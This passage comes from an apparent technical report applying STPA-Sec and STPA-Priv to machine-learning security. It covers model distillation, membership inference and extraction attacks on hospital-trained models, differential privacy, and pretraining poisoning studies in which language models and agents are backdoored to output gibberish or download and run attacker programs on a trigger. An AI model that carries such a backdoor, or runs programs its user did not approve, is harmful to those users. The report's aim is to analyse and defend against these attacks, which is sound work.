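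Finally, the operator has to know how many answers are enough to copy the model. For logistic regression, this number follows from the equation. For larger models, the company could estimate it by attacking its own product, for example by training students on increasing numbers of its answers and testing each one. OpenAI's two-student experiment is a step in this direction, although it varied the kind of information rather than the amount.

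Some releases do not show up in any of this feedback. According to Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026), foreign actors have been buying logs of conversations that other people held through legitimate accounts. Each account belongs to a genuine customer who sends a normal number of queries, so the company sees no pattern. To cover this case, H-1 would have to mention parties who may later pool their answers, which the company could hardly monitor. The company could only make each answer less useful for training.

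Developers have been moving in that direction by protecting hidden reasoning. OpenAI reports that in internal tests, attacks recovering the reasoning behind an earlier answer succeeded 54.0% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with its original safeguards, and 0.2% against GPT-6.2 Astra with updated ones. Because the tests used two different models, the new safeguards may not account for the whole drop. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives early evidence that new methods have cut the amount of data harvested by around 90 to 99%. A company can estimate only the harvesting it can detect, so the true reduction may be smaller.

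Measures against misuse also burden honest customers, which is why L-5 is on the list. According to 日本時事新聞, Anthropic says it blocks fewer than 0.1% of legitimate requests, but concedes that it charges for blocked requests and has made some developers change their programs. OpenAI published no comparable rate. Toner (2026) told a US Senate committee that AI companies have to trade off preventing misuse against easy access to their products.

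### Whether imitation should be on the list at all

Engineers should not necessarily have to prevent imitation just because the owner objects to it. The customer paid for the answers, and learning from a product after buying it is an ordinary part of competition. Cheaper imitations also benefit other stakeholders, including customers who cannot afford the original. A requirement may do little except annoy customers if ordinary use violates it, as with the two-feature model.

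Critics also doubt that the developers are entitled to complain. The Indian Express' *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of distilling Claude* reports that, after Anthropic's accusation, Elon Musk called the company "guilty" over its own training data. Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data* notes that the accusers are widely criticized for training on other people's data without permission. Distillation reportedly also happens in the other direction. Tom's Hardware cites a newspaper's claim that Thinking Machines, a US company, used Kimi K2.5, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and other models to generate early training data.

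STPA-Sec offers no way to decide who is in the right, and the owners' complaint may be both sincere and hypocritical. The charge of hypocrisy weakens the case for imposing burdens on others, such as privacy risks or blocked requests, to prevent L-4. It has no bearing on L-1, because a cyberattack harms its victim just as much whether or not the developer of the original model also took data without permission.

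That safety argument depends on the model having skills worth restricting. A competitor who can predict which film a viewer will enjoy is unlikely to hurt anyone. A company selling a film-prediction model could reasonably leave imitation off its list, record the decision, and rely on prices and contracts while still protecting the model file. The fraud company has a stronger reason to keep H-1, because its customers lose money when criminals can predict the scores. For a language model that can help with cyberattacks, L-1 justifies limits even on customers who break no technical rule, but those limits should focus on the answers that transfer dangerous skills. Those answers are hard to identify because OpenAI found that benign work may transfer such skills too.

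## A model trained on hospital records: defining training-data leakage

The company that sold fraud scores risked losing its model, but when a hospital offers a model trained on its patients' records, an outsider's queries can harm the patients, who neither own nor use the model. Membership inference is the simplest attack of this kind because the attacker tries to learn only whether a given record was in the training data.

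### The Texas hospital experiment

Shokri, Stronati and colleagues (2016), in *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models*, studied whether an attacker can tell if a particular record was used to train a model. Geneticists had already studied a similar question and found that published statistics about a pool of DNA can reveal whether one person's genome is in the pool.

One of the team's datasets came from public files on hospital stays in Texas between 2006 and 2009. Each record covered one stay and listed the diagnosis, any outside cause of injury, the procedures, and details such as age and length of stay. The team gave 10,000 of the 67,330 records to Google's Prediction API, a service that trained a model on a customer's data and answered queries. The model predicted which of 100 common procedures was the patient's main one. The researchers did not try to identify any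 patient.

The attacker in this experiment holds a complete record, including the correct procedure. They send the record to the model and get back 100 probabilities, one for each procedure, but see neither the parameters nor the type of model. A model is often surer of an answer it has trained on, but it is also sure about easy cases it has never seen. The attacker therefore has to learn what its answers look like for members and for strangers, and does so with substitutes, which the paper calls shadow models:

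1. The attacker collects records that resemble the hospital's.
2. They use the same service to train several substitute models (ten for the Texas data), keeping a note of which records went into each.
3. They query each substitute with its own training records and with an equal number of other records, and label the answers "in" or "out".
4. They train an attack model on these labelled answers, with a separate version for each procedure.
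5. They send the target record to the hospital's model and pass the answer to the attack model, which says "in" or "out".

An attacker with no similar records can invent some. In a test on shopping histories, the attack's precision (the share of alleged members who really were) was 93.5% when the substitute models were trained on real records, and 79.5% when the attacker invented the records knowing only how common each purchase was.

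The team tested the attack on equal numbers of members and non-members, so guessing would be right half the time. Precision against the Google-trained hospital model was about 66% overall, and above 85% for more than 20 of the 100 procedures. Against the team's own neural network, trained on the hospital data, precision was 77%, and the attack found 95% of the members.

Siva Kumar and colleagues list membership inference and model stealing among the attacks that break no access rule. However, they describe this experiment as predicting a patient's main procedure, which is what the model was built to do. The leak is the extra information about whose records were used to train the model.

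### Why overfitting matters

A model is overfitted if it does much better on its training records than on new ones. The Google-trained hospital model correctly classified 67% of its training records and 52% of new ones. An attacker can exploit this gap, and in the team's tests a wider gap usually meant a more successful attack. When the shopping model sorted customers into two groups, it was almost equally accurate on customers in its training data and new ones, and the attack's precision was 50.5%, about the same as guessing. With 100 groups, the model's accuracy was 99.9% on training customers and 65.9% on new ones, and the attack's precision rose to 93.5%.

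Leakage depended on the type of model as well as on overfitting. On the same shopping data, one model from Amazon's service had a wider gap between training and test accuracy than Google's model but leaked less.

Developers already want to reduce overfitting because it makes predictions worse. On the hospital data, a moderate penalty on large parameters, which reduces overfitting, cut the attack's accuracy from 83% to 66%, while the model's accuracy on new patients stayed at about 55%. A stronger penalty cut the attack's accuracy to 52%, but the model's accuracy on new patients fell to 35%. Returning only the most likely procedure, without probabilities, helped less and left the attack 73% accurate, because the model also makes different errors on patients in the training data than on other patients.

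Hospitals are probably more exposed to training-data leakage than most developers. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) notes that models trained on small hospital cohorts often memorise a good deal of their training data.

### Counting false accusations

An attacker using the method on real people would not have equal numbers of members and non-members. Suppose an insurer holds the records of 10,000 people, of whom 100 are in the training data. The attack on the team's own network found 95% of members, and its precision implies that it also wrongly labeled about 28% of non-members as members. At those rates, the insurer would correctly identify 95 members and mislabel roughly 2,800 other people, so only about 3% of the people it labeled as members would be in the training data.

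Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that average accuracy is the wrong measure of a membership-inference attack. They compare two imaginary attacks. One is certain about 0.1% of users and guesses about the rest, and the other is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first is a real threat to anyone. They propose fixing a low false-positive rate (FPR, the share of non-members wrongly identified as members), such as 0.1%, and reporting the true-positive rate (TPR, the share of members correctly identified) at that level.

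They also developed a stronger attack, the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA). It considers how hard each record is, because a model may be confident about a routine hip replacement whether or not it has seen that patient. The attacker trains many substitutes, half with the target record and half without it, and notes the probability p that each gives to the correct answer. They convert p to ln(p/(1−p)), the same function as in the fraud-score example, because the converted values roughly follow a bell curve. This gives one curve for the "in" models and another for the "out" models. The attacker then queries the real model, converts its answer to a value c, and calculates

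Λ = (height of the "in" curve at c) / (height of the "out" curve at c)

A large Λ means that the answer is much more typical of a model that trained on the record than of one that did not. The attacker claims that the record was in the training data only when Λ is above a threshold high enough to keep false claims rare.

On a standard set of small photographs, LiRA found 8.4% of members at an FPR of 0.1%, while the older method of Shokri and colleagues found 0.3%. The overall accuracy of the two methods was closer, at 63.8% for LiRA and 59.6% for the older method. Records unlike the rest of the training data were easier to identify, so a patient with a rare combination of diagnoses may well be more exposed than the average suggests.

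Carlini and colleagues also ran LiRA on the Texas data, where it found 33.2% of members at an FPR of 0.1%. For the insurer's list, that would mean about 33 correct accusations and 10 false ones. The researchers consider the Texas data too simple to be a meaningful benchmark and report the result only in an appendix.

*Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) concludes that the attack's effectiveness has been overstated. Its advantage shrinks considerably when developers prevent overfitting or start from a model already trained on other data, and neither precaution makes the model less useful. Precision also drops substantially when members are scarce and the attacker must set the threshold using substitutes. The scores still rank records usefully, but the small set of records the attack is most confident about is unstable. A hospital that trains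 its model carefully would probably face a weaker attack than the Texas figure suggests.

### Language models and a text seen once

Membership should be harder to infer for large language models than for the hospital model, because their training data are enormous and they are often trained on each text only once. Until recently it was unclear whether attacks on them failed for these reasons or because researchers lacked the resources to train enough substitutes.

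In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 models of 10 million to 1 billion parameters on web text and attacked them with LiRA, using 128 substitute models at a time. They measured success by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen member gets a higher score than a randomly chosen non-member, so random guessing gives 0.5. When the models were trained on each text once, the AUC stayed below 0.7 at every size and was 0.553 for the largest. Training a 44-million-parameter model twice on half as much text, instead of once on the full amount, raised the AUC from 0.620 to 0.744.

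Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, came closer to real practice. They repeated an official training stage of OLMo 2 1B, an openly documented language model, but replaced some of the training text with their own documents. They prepared 7,814 pairs of documents matched on source, length and difficulty, and inserted one from each pair at random. The developer had published its own run with the same data order, so the team could compare two models that differed in little except the inserted documents, which is a better comparison than any real attacker would have.

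Even so, the attack found only 3.8% of the documents inserted once, at an FPR of 1%. If members were as rare as on the insurer's list, about 4% of its positive results would be correct. A refined score found 8.8% of the documents, and setting a separate threshold for each type of source raised this to 31.4%. Attacks without a comparison model were barely better than chance.

Two other results matter more for a hospital. First, the attack could identify most documents at the same FPR once the model had seen them between four and eight times. Hospital notes often contain text repeated from earlier visits, and developers often train on a small specialist dataset several times, so a patient's text may be closer to the repeated documents than to those seen once. Second, collections are much easier to detect than single documents. With 13 matched pairs, a statistical test would detect training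 on the collection 80% of the time. An outsider might therefore learn that a particular clinic's patients were in the data without being confident that any one patient was.

Banaei and colleagues also found that scientific papers they had never inserted became more predictable to the model because they had inserted similar ones. This effect was larger than that of inserting a particular paper. An attacker who noticed only that the model had improved on a certain kind of text would wrongly identify many non-members as members.

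Results were similar in *OLMo-Detect* (2026), a benchmark that covers several training stages. The best attack reached an AUC of 0.68, although curated mathematical data were much easier to detect than other types. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) adds that "member" is not a clear-cut category for ordinary text. A document outside the training data may overlap heavily with one inside it, and a paraphrase may keep the sensitive facts without matching the original. For example, a lightly edited copy of a patient's discharge letter is as revealing as the letter itself.

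### When a model reproduces a record

In training-data extraction, the attacker gets all or part of a record from the model and can learn facts they did not know, whereas in membership inference they already have the record. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual test for extraction. The researcher takes 100 tokens from the training data, gives the model the first 50, and checks whether it continues with exactly the other 50. An attacker might similarly give the model the opening lines of a patient's letter to try to get the rest.

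An exact match does not prove that the model memorised the text, because much of a hospital letter is standard wording that a model could complete without having seen that letter. *Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (2026) gives the extreme case of asking a model to repeat a passage, which works equally well for passages it never trained on. It proposes measuring how likely the model is to produce comparable text from outside the training data, and counting a match as extraction only if the model is clearly more likely to produce the matching text.

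*Extracting books from production language models* (2026) tested four commercial models on fourteen books and recovered two entire copyrighted novels almost word for word from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It does not claim that this model memorises more than the others in general. Novels this famous probably appear many times in training data, and earlier work summarised in *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) found that extraction becomes easier with repetition and with larger models. One patient's letter in a huge dataset is less likely to be extracted, but the same summary notes that early attacks also recovered rare and sensitive passages, so rarity does not fully protect it.

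Hayes and colleagues found no correlation between extraction and membership inference. A developer who has tested only for membership inference therefore can't assume that the model won't reproduce a record.

### What the loss is

Training-data leakage is a loss that occurs when someone not entitled to know learns that a person is in a sensitive dataset, or when the model reproduces a record, or an identifiable part of one, to someone not entitled to see it.

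The harm from the first form depends on what all the members have in common. Suppose a clinic trains a dosing model only on patients with HIV. An employer has an employee's age, weight and routine blood results from a company medical, but no diagnosis. If the employer finds out that this record was used to train the model, it learns that the employee has HIV. Most people would object to that even if the employer did nothing with the information, so it passes the test for a loss.

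The pages in a public web crawl may have nothing in common except that they were online, so learning that a page was in the crawl tells an attacker almost nothing about its author. For copyright reasons, a writer may still want to know whether their work was included, but that is a different loss, and in that case membership inference helps the writer. The second form of the loss can still matter. If someone once posted another person's medical file online, a model that reproduces it can show it to people who would never have found the page.

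The Texas dataset lies between these cases. It covers all kinds of hospital stays, so membership reveals only that a stay was among the 10,000 records chosen for training. The attacker would also need the whole record, including the diagnosis, to test for membership. The experiment is therefore good evidence of how the attack works, but it does not show much harm to patients like those in the dataset.

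The loss should also exclude what a model reveals about people in general. If a model shows that smokers with a certain cough often have cancer, anyone who meets such a smoker can infer that the smoker may have cancer, whether or not the smoker's record was in the training data. Shokri and colleagues point out that no developer of a useful model can prevent this, because the pattern holds for the whole population. They limit the privacy question to what the model reveals about people in its training data beyond what it reveals about everyone else.

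### A vulnerability with a number

Given that limit, the hazard is that the model's outputs depend detectably on one person's record. The developers can control this state by choosing the data and the training method. The state may do no harm, for instance if nobody outside the hospital ever queries the model.

Monitoring accounts helps against model extraction but is nearly useless against training-data leakage, because in two of Shokri and colleagues' three ways of obtaining data for the substitute models, the attacker queries the real model only once. The vulnerable state already exists when training ends, so the developers have to prevent it during training or withhold the model.

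Differential privacy turns "depend detectably" into a measurable statement. It is a property of a training procedure that involves some randomness. A procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for any two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and any set S of models that training could produce,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

Adding or removing one record can make any result at most e^ε times as likely, plus a small allowance δ. A smaller ε puts a tighter limit on how much one record can affect the result's probability.

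The limit on membership inference follows directly. Let D contain a patient's record and D′ be the same data without it, and let S be all the models for which the attacker would say "member". The probability on the left is then the chance of a correct accusation, and the one on the right is the chance of a false one, so

TPR ≤ e^ε · FPR + δ

With δ = 0 and an FPR of 0.1%, ε = 1 limits the TPR to 2.718 × 0.1%, or about 0.27%. If the insurer's list again has 100 members among 10,000 people, the attack would name on average fewer than one member and about ten non-members. With ε = 8, e^ε is about 2,981, so the limit is 298%, which has no effect because a TPR cannot exceed 100%. Applying the definition to the answer "not a member" lowers the limit to 99.97%, which is still too high to be useful.

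The formula also gives a lower bound on ε, for a given δ, from a measured attack result. LiRA's 33.2% true-positive rate on the Texas data is 332 times its FPR, so, apart from sampling error, no procedure with δ = 0 and ε below 5.8 could have produced that result.

The limit holds against any attack, including ones that nobody has invented yet, but enforcing it reduces the model's accuracy. The usual method restricts how much each training example can change the parameters and adds random noise to each change. In one of Carlini and colleagues' tests on photographs, light noise reduced accuracy from 84.0% to 73.9%, and heavier noise reduced it to 36.9%. They also found that with very small amounts of noise, LiRA did no better than chance even though the proven ε was very large, so a model with a useless guarantee may still resist the best available attack. A hospital could reasonably accept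 such a model for internal use, but it would be relying on nobody finding a better attack.

The Texas files contain one record for each stay, so a patient with four stays has four records. If each record has ε = 1 and δ = 0, the patient has ε = 4, and the limit at an FPR of 0.1% rises from 0.27% to 5.5%. Patients with the most stays get the weakest protection unless the developers define the guarantee per patient rather than per record. A relative's record may also mention the patient's illness, and neither guarantee covers that.

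### STPA-Priv and the smart television

Stuart Shapiro at MITRE developed STPA-Priv, a privacy version of STPA. In *Privacy Risk Analysis Based on System Control Structures*, his colleague Snyder (2016) presents it as an adaptation of STPA-Sec. It replaces the term "losses" with "adverse consequences", on the grounds that "loss" is less useful for privacy than for safety or security. The analyst has to take these consequences from a published privacy framework, because there are several and they differ on what a privacy harm is. The analyst still identifies vulnerabilities and turns them into privacy constraints, but looks for privacy-compromising control actions instead of unsafe ones. The control structure diagram may include controls without feedback, such as a privacy policy that the user accepts by using the product.

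The worked example is a smart television that recognises what is on the screen and sends viewing data to the manufacturer, which combines it with demographic information and delivers advertisements to other devices in the home. The analysis uses Calo's two categories of harm, the perception of unwanted surveillance and the forced or unanticipated use of personal information. One vulnerability is that the user wants to switch off the collection but cannot work out how. The analysis lists ten faulty control actions, each with at least one cause. For example, a child or a visitor may watch the television without having the authority to change its settings.

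The hazard and the loss are again hard to separate. Another vulnerability, that the advertisements may make a user perceive unwanted surveillance, is almost the same as the first harm. A better example of a vulnerability would be that the television uses one person's viewing to choose advertisements for another.

One of the ten actions comes close to training-data leakage. The manufacturer shares combined data, and an analytics company may recover a single household's viewing from them. A trained model also summarizes many people's data, and someone may recover one person's data from it.

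Nobody seems to have made that connection in a published STPA-Priv analysis. The only two privacy papers in the survey by Qi and colleagues model the system in use and leave out its development, where leakage mostly arises. Snyder's presentation also lists trials on real projects and a controlled comparison with other methods as future work, so there is little evidence of how well STPA-Priv performs even on televisions.

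Calo's second harm also applies to the hospital case, because patients who gave information to receive treatment may not expect the hospital to use it to train a model for sale. Under this framework, that use is itself an adverse consequence, even if the model never leaks anything. An analyst who started from membership inference would probably miss this harm.

### A loss list for the hospital model

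The lists below are original to this report and cover a hospital that lets outsiders query a model trained on its patients' records. Shokri and colleagues did not do an STPA-Sec analysis and give no list of losses.

| Label | Loss | Who objects |
|---|---|---|
| L-1 | Someone who is not entitled to know learns that a person is in a sensitive dataset | Patients |
| L-2 | Someone who is not entitled to it obtains a patient's record, or an identifiable part of it | Patients |
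| L-3 | A patient is injured or dies | Patients, doctors |
| L-4 | The hospital uses patients' records for a purpose they did not expect or accept | Patients, regulators |

The list excludes conclusions about a patient that someone could draw equally well if the model had not been trained on that patient's record. It also leaves out theft of the model, which a hospital that sells access to its model would probably want to add.

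| Label | Entry | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| H-1 | The model's outputs depend detectably on one patient's records | L-1, L-2 |
| H-2 | The model's outputs reveal that a particular clinic's or group's records were in the training data | L-1 |
| H-3 | The model reproduces passages from a patient's record more readily than comparable text from outside the training data | L-2 |
| H-4 | The model is too inaccurate for the decisions that doctors base on it | L-3 |
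| H-5 | The training data include records whose owners do not know of this use | L-4 |
| UCA-1 | The developers open the model to outsiders when nobody has measured its leakage at a low false-positive rate | H-1, H-2, H-3 |
| UCA-2 | The developers leave repeated copies of a patient's notes in the training data | H-1, H-3 |
| UCA-3 | The developers go on training after the model has stopped improving on new patients | H-1, H-3, H-4 |
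| UCA-4 | The developers add so much noise in training that the model misses treatable illness | H-4 |
| UCA-5 | The hospital does not tell patients about the model before it uses their records | H-5 |

The stakeholders have to choose a threshold for H-1. For the HIV clinic, ε = 1 for each patient might be sensible. A weaker limit could be acceptable for the Texas model, because knowing that someone is in its training data reveals so little about them. If the best protected model is not accurate enough for doctors to use, L-1 and L-3 conflict, and the hospital could resolve this by letting only its own staff query a more accurate model.

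H-2 is separate from H-1 because a privacy guarantee for each patient is weaker for a group of patients. If each of 13 patients has ε = 1, together they have ε = 13, which gives no practical protection. Whether H-2 belongs on the list depends on the group. If the group is all the patients of a general hospital, their presence in the data may already be public, since the hospital's name is on the model. If the group is the patients of an addiction clinic within the hospital, an outsider learns something new about how particular people's records were used only if they already know who attends the clinic.

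## A poisoned language model: defining loss of integrity in learned behaviour

Data poisoning changes the model itself, unlike the insurer's queries to the hospital's model, which only revealed something about patients. Developers of large language models face this risk in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, because most of the text they use comes from the public web, where anyone can publish.

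### The 250-document experiment

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando et al., 2025) reports how much planted text an attacker would need. Earlier researchers had assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. Larger models train on more data, so under that assumption the attack gets harder as models grow.

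The team trained models from scratch at four sizes, with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. They trained every size on about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a standard ratio, and also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They scattered 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random through each model's training text. Three runs of each combination produced 72 models.

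The poison implanted a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model was supposed to write gibberish after the trigger and normal text otherwise. The team measured the gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when the words are hard to predict. When perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger, the text was visibly broken.

One hundred poisoned documents did not produce a working backdoor, but 250 did at all four model sizes, raising perplexity after the trigger by more than 200. Those 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's training tokens and 0.00016% of the largest model's.

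The number of poisoned examples also mattered more than their share of the data in two smaller experiments. In one, the team resumed training an existing model and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. In the other, they fine-tuned chat models (trained them further on a small dataset) to answer harmful requests when a trigger was present. For one of the chat models, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the attack's success.

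Souly and colleagues did not test whether their backdoors survive realistic post-training, the later stages that turn a raw model into a helpful and safe assistant. In the German experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The researchers studied only a few simple behaviours and left open whether complex ones need more documents. Anthropic describes the implanted behaviours as low-stakes in its own account of the study and says it is unclear whether the pattern holds for larger models. It adds that an attacker's main difficulty has always been getting any chosen text into the training data at all, rather than the number of documents.

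### Follow-up studies in 2026

*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) warns against drawing broad conclusions from the result, because writing gibberish is far simpler than stealing data and the models tested were much smaller than the most capable ones in use.

*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (Hu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tested a more dangerous behaviour in agents, language models that carry out actions such as running commands on a computer. The researchers poisoned only the pretraining data, then put the models through three stages of clean post-training. The poison was meant to make the finished agent download and run a program of the attacker's choice when the trigger appeared. With poison at 0.1% of the data, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, did this at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7% of the test requests, and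 in about half of all attempts. The trigger in that test was ordinary text that could occur in a user's own request. With a rare string as the trigger, the figure was 10.5%. Developers therefore can't count on clean post-training to remove a backdoor.

Their results give less support to the figure of 250. In all five runs with 250 documents, the finished agent never issued the command. With 50,000 documents and the rare trigger, it issued the command for 0.6%, 20.8% and 0.8% of requests at the smallest, middle and largest model sizes. Each percentage comes from a single run, and they vary too much to show whether the number of documents needed stays constant. Two of the researchers also worked on the 2025 study, so their work is not an independent check on it.

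*SilentCall* (2026) also finds that the number of poisoned examples matters more than their share of the training data, but it finds that a higher number is needed. In 161 fine-tuning runs on a 4-billion-parameter model, no backdoor worked reliably with fewer than 750 poisoned examples, whatever the amount of clean data, and success became common only at about 1,000 or more.

*Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that another backdoor, which made models answer harmful requests, stopped working after clean preference training, in which a model learns to favour the better of two answers. Hu and colleagues' backdoor hardly changed after training on preferences from the same collection, perhaps because those examples concern harmful answers rather than downloading programs.

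Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, used poison without a trigger that made models favour one of two competing companies. Before post-training, the effect was about as strong in a model with 1.3 billion parameters as in one with 65 million. After clean fine-tuning, the smallest model kept about 40% of the effect and the two largest kept less than 15%.

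They also looked at the difficulty that Anthropic mentions, and estimated that comments by outsiders could get into the training data through about 0.13% of the pages in a large web crawl. That is more documents than Wikipedia contributes to one widely used open dataset. The estimate comes from simulated comments and a single set of data filters, so it could be quite different for a commercial developer.

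### What integrity means when nobody wrote the behaviour down

Siva Kumar and colleagues use the usual security definition of integrity for machine learning, as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system. They list poisoning as an attack on integrity, although they also say it breaks no access rule. By a strict reading of their definition, the 250-document case involved no breach, because anyone may publish a web page, the developers chose to collect it, and their own training run set the parameters.

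An engineer who suspects tampering with a conventional program can compare it with a known-good copy. This check fails for a poisoned model because its file is the one its developers produced, and a clean copy never existed. To make one, they would have to identify the poisoned documents and train again without them. Even two models trained on the same data can behave differently. Hu and colleagues trained each of their main poisoned models with three random seeds, and at the middle size the backdoor worked on 24.4% of requests in one run and 83.5% in another.

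The engineer could also compare a conventional program with its specification. The closest thing to a specification for a language model is a set of tests, and a backdoor barely affects the test results. Hu and colleagues' poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on general benchmarks, against 58.3% for the clean model. On requests without the trigger, the finished agents issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of samples. Trying phrases that resemble a trigger doesn't help much either, because Souly and colleagues found that their models usually behaved normally on such phrases.

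Realistic testing might do better, because Hu and colleagues' ordinary-text trigger worked just as well in wordings that never appeared in the poisoned data. A developer who tried the agent on the intended customers' real requests might have set it off by chance.

A definition of integrity for learned behaviour therefore has to refer to what the model does, not who changed it. Learned behaviour could be said to have integrity when the model stays within the limits its stakeholders have set, on every input it could receive in use, including untested ones. For example, an agent might be limited to running programs its user has approved, or a chatbot to answering in the customer's language. The limits have to be this specific for the same reason that "wrong prediction" was too broad a hazard for the tumour classifier.

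Like the definition of a hazard in STPA-Sec, this definition leaves out causes. Its weakness is that developers cannot test every input, so they can say at most that they have found no violation. The phrase "loss of integrity" is also slightly misleading, since a model poisoned in pretraining never had integrity.

### What practitioners told interviewers

Some practitioners had described this problem before language models were widely used. Shukla and colleagues (2021) interviewed 20 people from 15 organisations, including banks, retailers and technology firms. Nine were managers, four developers, four security experts or consultants, two academics and one a regulator. The first of the seven themes the team drew from the transcripts is that a learning system's valid and hacked outputs are hard to tell apart.

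One interviewee wondered how an operator could know "if this is the system just acting up or if it is being attacked". Another compared an AI system to a GPS receiver, whose position a driver can check against other sensors or a paper map if it seems doubtful. The interviewee's organisation had no equivalent check for its AI system. Shukla and colleagues explain that people use these systems to find patterns they would not have found themselves, so a surprising output may be a valuable discovery or a sign of tampering.

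A study of this size can show that some experienced people see a problem and how they describe it, but not how common the problem is, particularly as the paper does not give the number of interviewees behind each theme. The interviewees also did not sort a mixture of hacked and valid outputs, so the study does not test whether they could tell them apart. The team had reached the same conclusion in an earlier phase of the project, which makes the interviews weaker as independent support.

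The poisoning experiments are better evidence for the claim itself, because the researchers knew which models they had poisoned and ordinary tests still did not distinguish them from the clean ones.

### Altered behaviour as a hazard

The planted documents belong in a scenario under the test for losses, hazards and scenarios. Modified training data could count as a hazard in the generic system if the analysis covered training. But a collection of web text will always contain pages that strangers have written or changed, so for a language model, modified training data is closer to a normal operating condition, like an aircraft being in flight, than to a hazard.

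The altered behaviour is a hazard when it causes harm through something the model controls. Siva Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment on a model that predicts doses of warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots. Adding malicious samples at a rate of 8% changed the predicted dose by about 75% for half of the patients. A wrong prediction harms patients only if they take that dose, which could cause bleeding or a stroke.

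The table below, original to this reference, applies this version to an agent like the one Hu and colleagues trained.

| Label | Entry | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| L-1 | The user loses files, or people who are not entitled to the files obtain them | |
| H-1 | The user's computer runs a program that the user has not approved | L-1 |
| UCA-1 | The agent issues a command to download and run a program when the user's task does not need it | H-1 |
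| UCA-2 | The surrounding software does not ask the user to confirm when the agent wants to run an outside program | H-1 |
| Scenario A | An attacker planted text in the pretraining data, and the model learned to issue the command when a trigger appears | UCA-1 |
| Scenario B | Honest but outdated guides in the training data recommend a download from an address that now belongs to someone else | UCA-1 |

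Hu and colleagues recommend checking the agent's actions before they take effect, because the agent has to issue a command whatever the trigger is. Such a check prevents UCA-2 in both scenarios. The model would still have the backdoor, but H-1 would be much less likely. The check would also help if an attacker had corrupted the agent's stored memory instead of its training data.

### Altered behaviour as a loss

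A company that sells the model itself can't rely on such checks, because its customers decide what to connect the model to. Its product is the model's behaviour, so customers who learned that a stranger could make their model write gibberish would probably consider it spoiled even if the trigger had never appeared, much as they would refuse food that somebody had tampered with.

A customer might object to the altered behaviour only because of what could happen later, in which case it is still a hazard rather than a loss. That is a reasonable position, as it was for a damaged reputation. The table below, also original to this reference, assumes that stakeholders object to the altered behaviour in itself.

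| Label | Entry | Leads to |
|---|---|---|
| L-1 | Customers receive a model with behaviour that they would have refused if they had known about it | |
| L-2 | Customers cannot use the model for the work they bought it for | |
| H-1 | A few hundred documents from unchecked sources can determine how the model responds to some inputs | L-1, L-2 |
| H-2 | The developers cannot trace a behaviour to the documents that caused it | L-2 |
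| UCA-1 | The developers add a web source to the training data when strangers can edit it and nobody screens the edits | H-1 |
| UCA-2 | The developers release the model when they have measured only its average quality | H-1 |
| UCA-3 | The developers do not record where each training document came from | H-2 |

Differential privacy would in principle limit poisoning as well as leakage, but its guarantee weakens for a set of documents as it does for a group of patients. With ε = 0.1 for each document and δ = 0, the guarantee allows 250 documents to make a backdoored model up to e^25, or about 72 billion, times as likely as it would be without them, so it is useless. To reduce the factor to e, the developers would need ε = 0.004, and the noise required would presumably ruin the model.

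The remaining option is to control the sources. Hu and colleagues and Graf and colleagues both suggest giving less weight to web text that people can add anonymously. H-1 is still hard to avoid, because 250 poisoned documents were enough at every model size that Souly and colleagues trained, at least when the attack aimed to make the model output gibberish and the model had not yet been post-trained.

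Engineers using the first table can leave the model alone and guard its actions, but those using the second have to deal with the training data and the release tests. A company that sells a finished agent probably needs both.

### Corruption that nobody intended

Learned behaviour can go wrong in the same way without an attacker. Shukla and colleagues mention a skin-cancer detector for which ruler marks acted as a trigger. It classified every image containing them as melanoma, because most of the malignant lesions in its training images had a ruler beside them. Developers often test a model on examples held back from the training data, but that would not have revealed the error, because the held-back images would have had the same pattern of rulers.

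Mistaken labels can have a similar effect, for instance if a tired doctor marks a batch of malignant lesions as benign. Drift is a change in the inputs a model receives in use, for example after a clinic buys a new camera. The model does not change, but it may no longer stay within its limits. In an STPA-Sec analysis of the tumour classifier, poisoned labels, mistaken labels and the new camera can all lead to the hazard that a patient with cancer goes home without treatment.

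STPA-Sec treats accidents and attacks together in any system, and the same reasoning applies here. A second examination by a doctor protects the patient in either case, so staff need not first determine whether they face an attack or a fault. Shukla and colleagues recommend using the checks that managers already run for drift to look for tampering as well. An analysis restricted to deliberate interference, like the data-flow study of vehicle updates, would miss accidental faults such as the ruler.

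The case against is that an attacker chooses the corruption. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, corrupted a share s of the training text with no hidden trigger in mind and measured the relative increase Δ in perplexity on clean text, where a higher value means a worse model. The results roughly followed a power law:

Δ ≈ C·s^a

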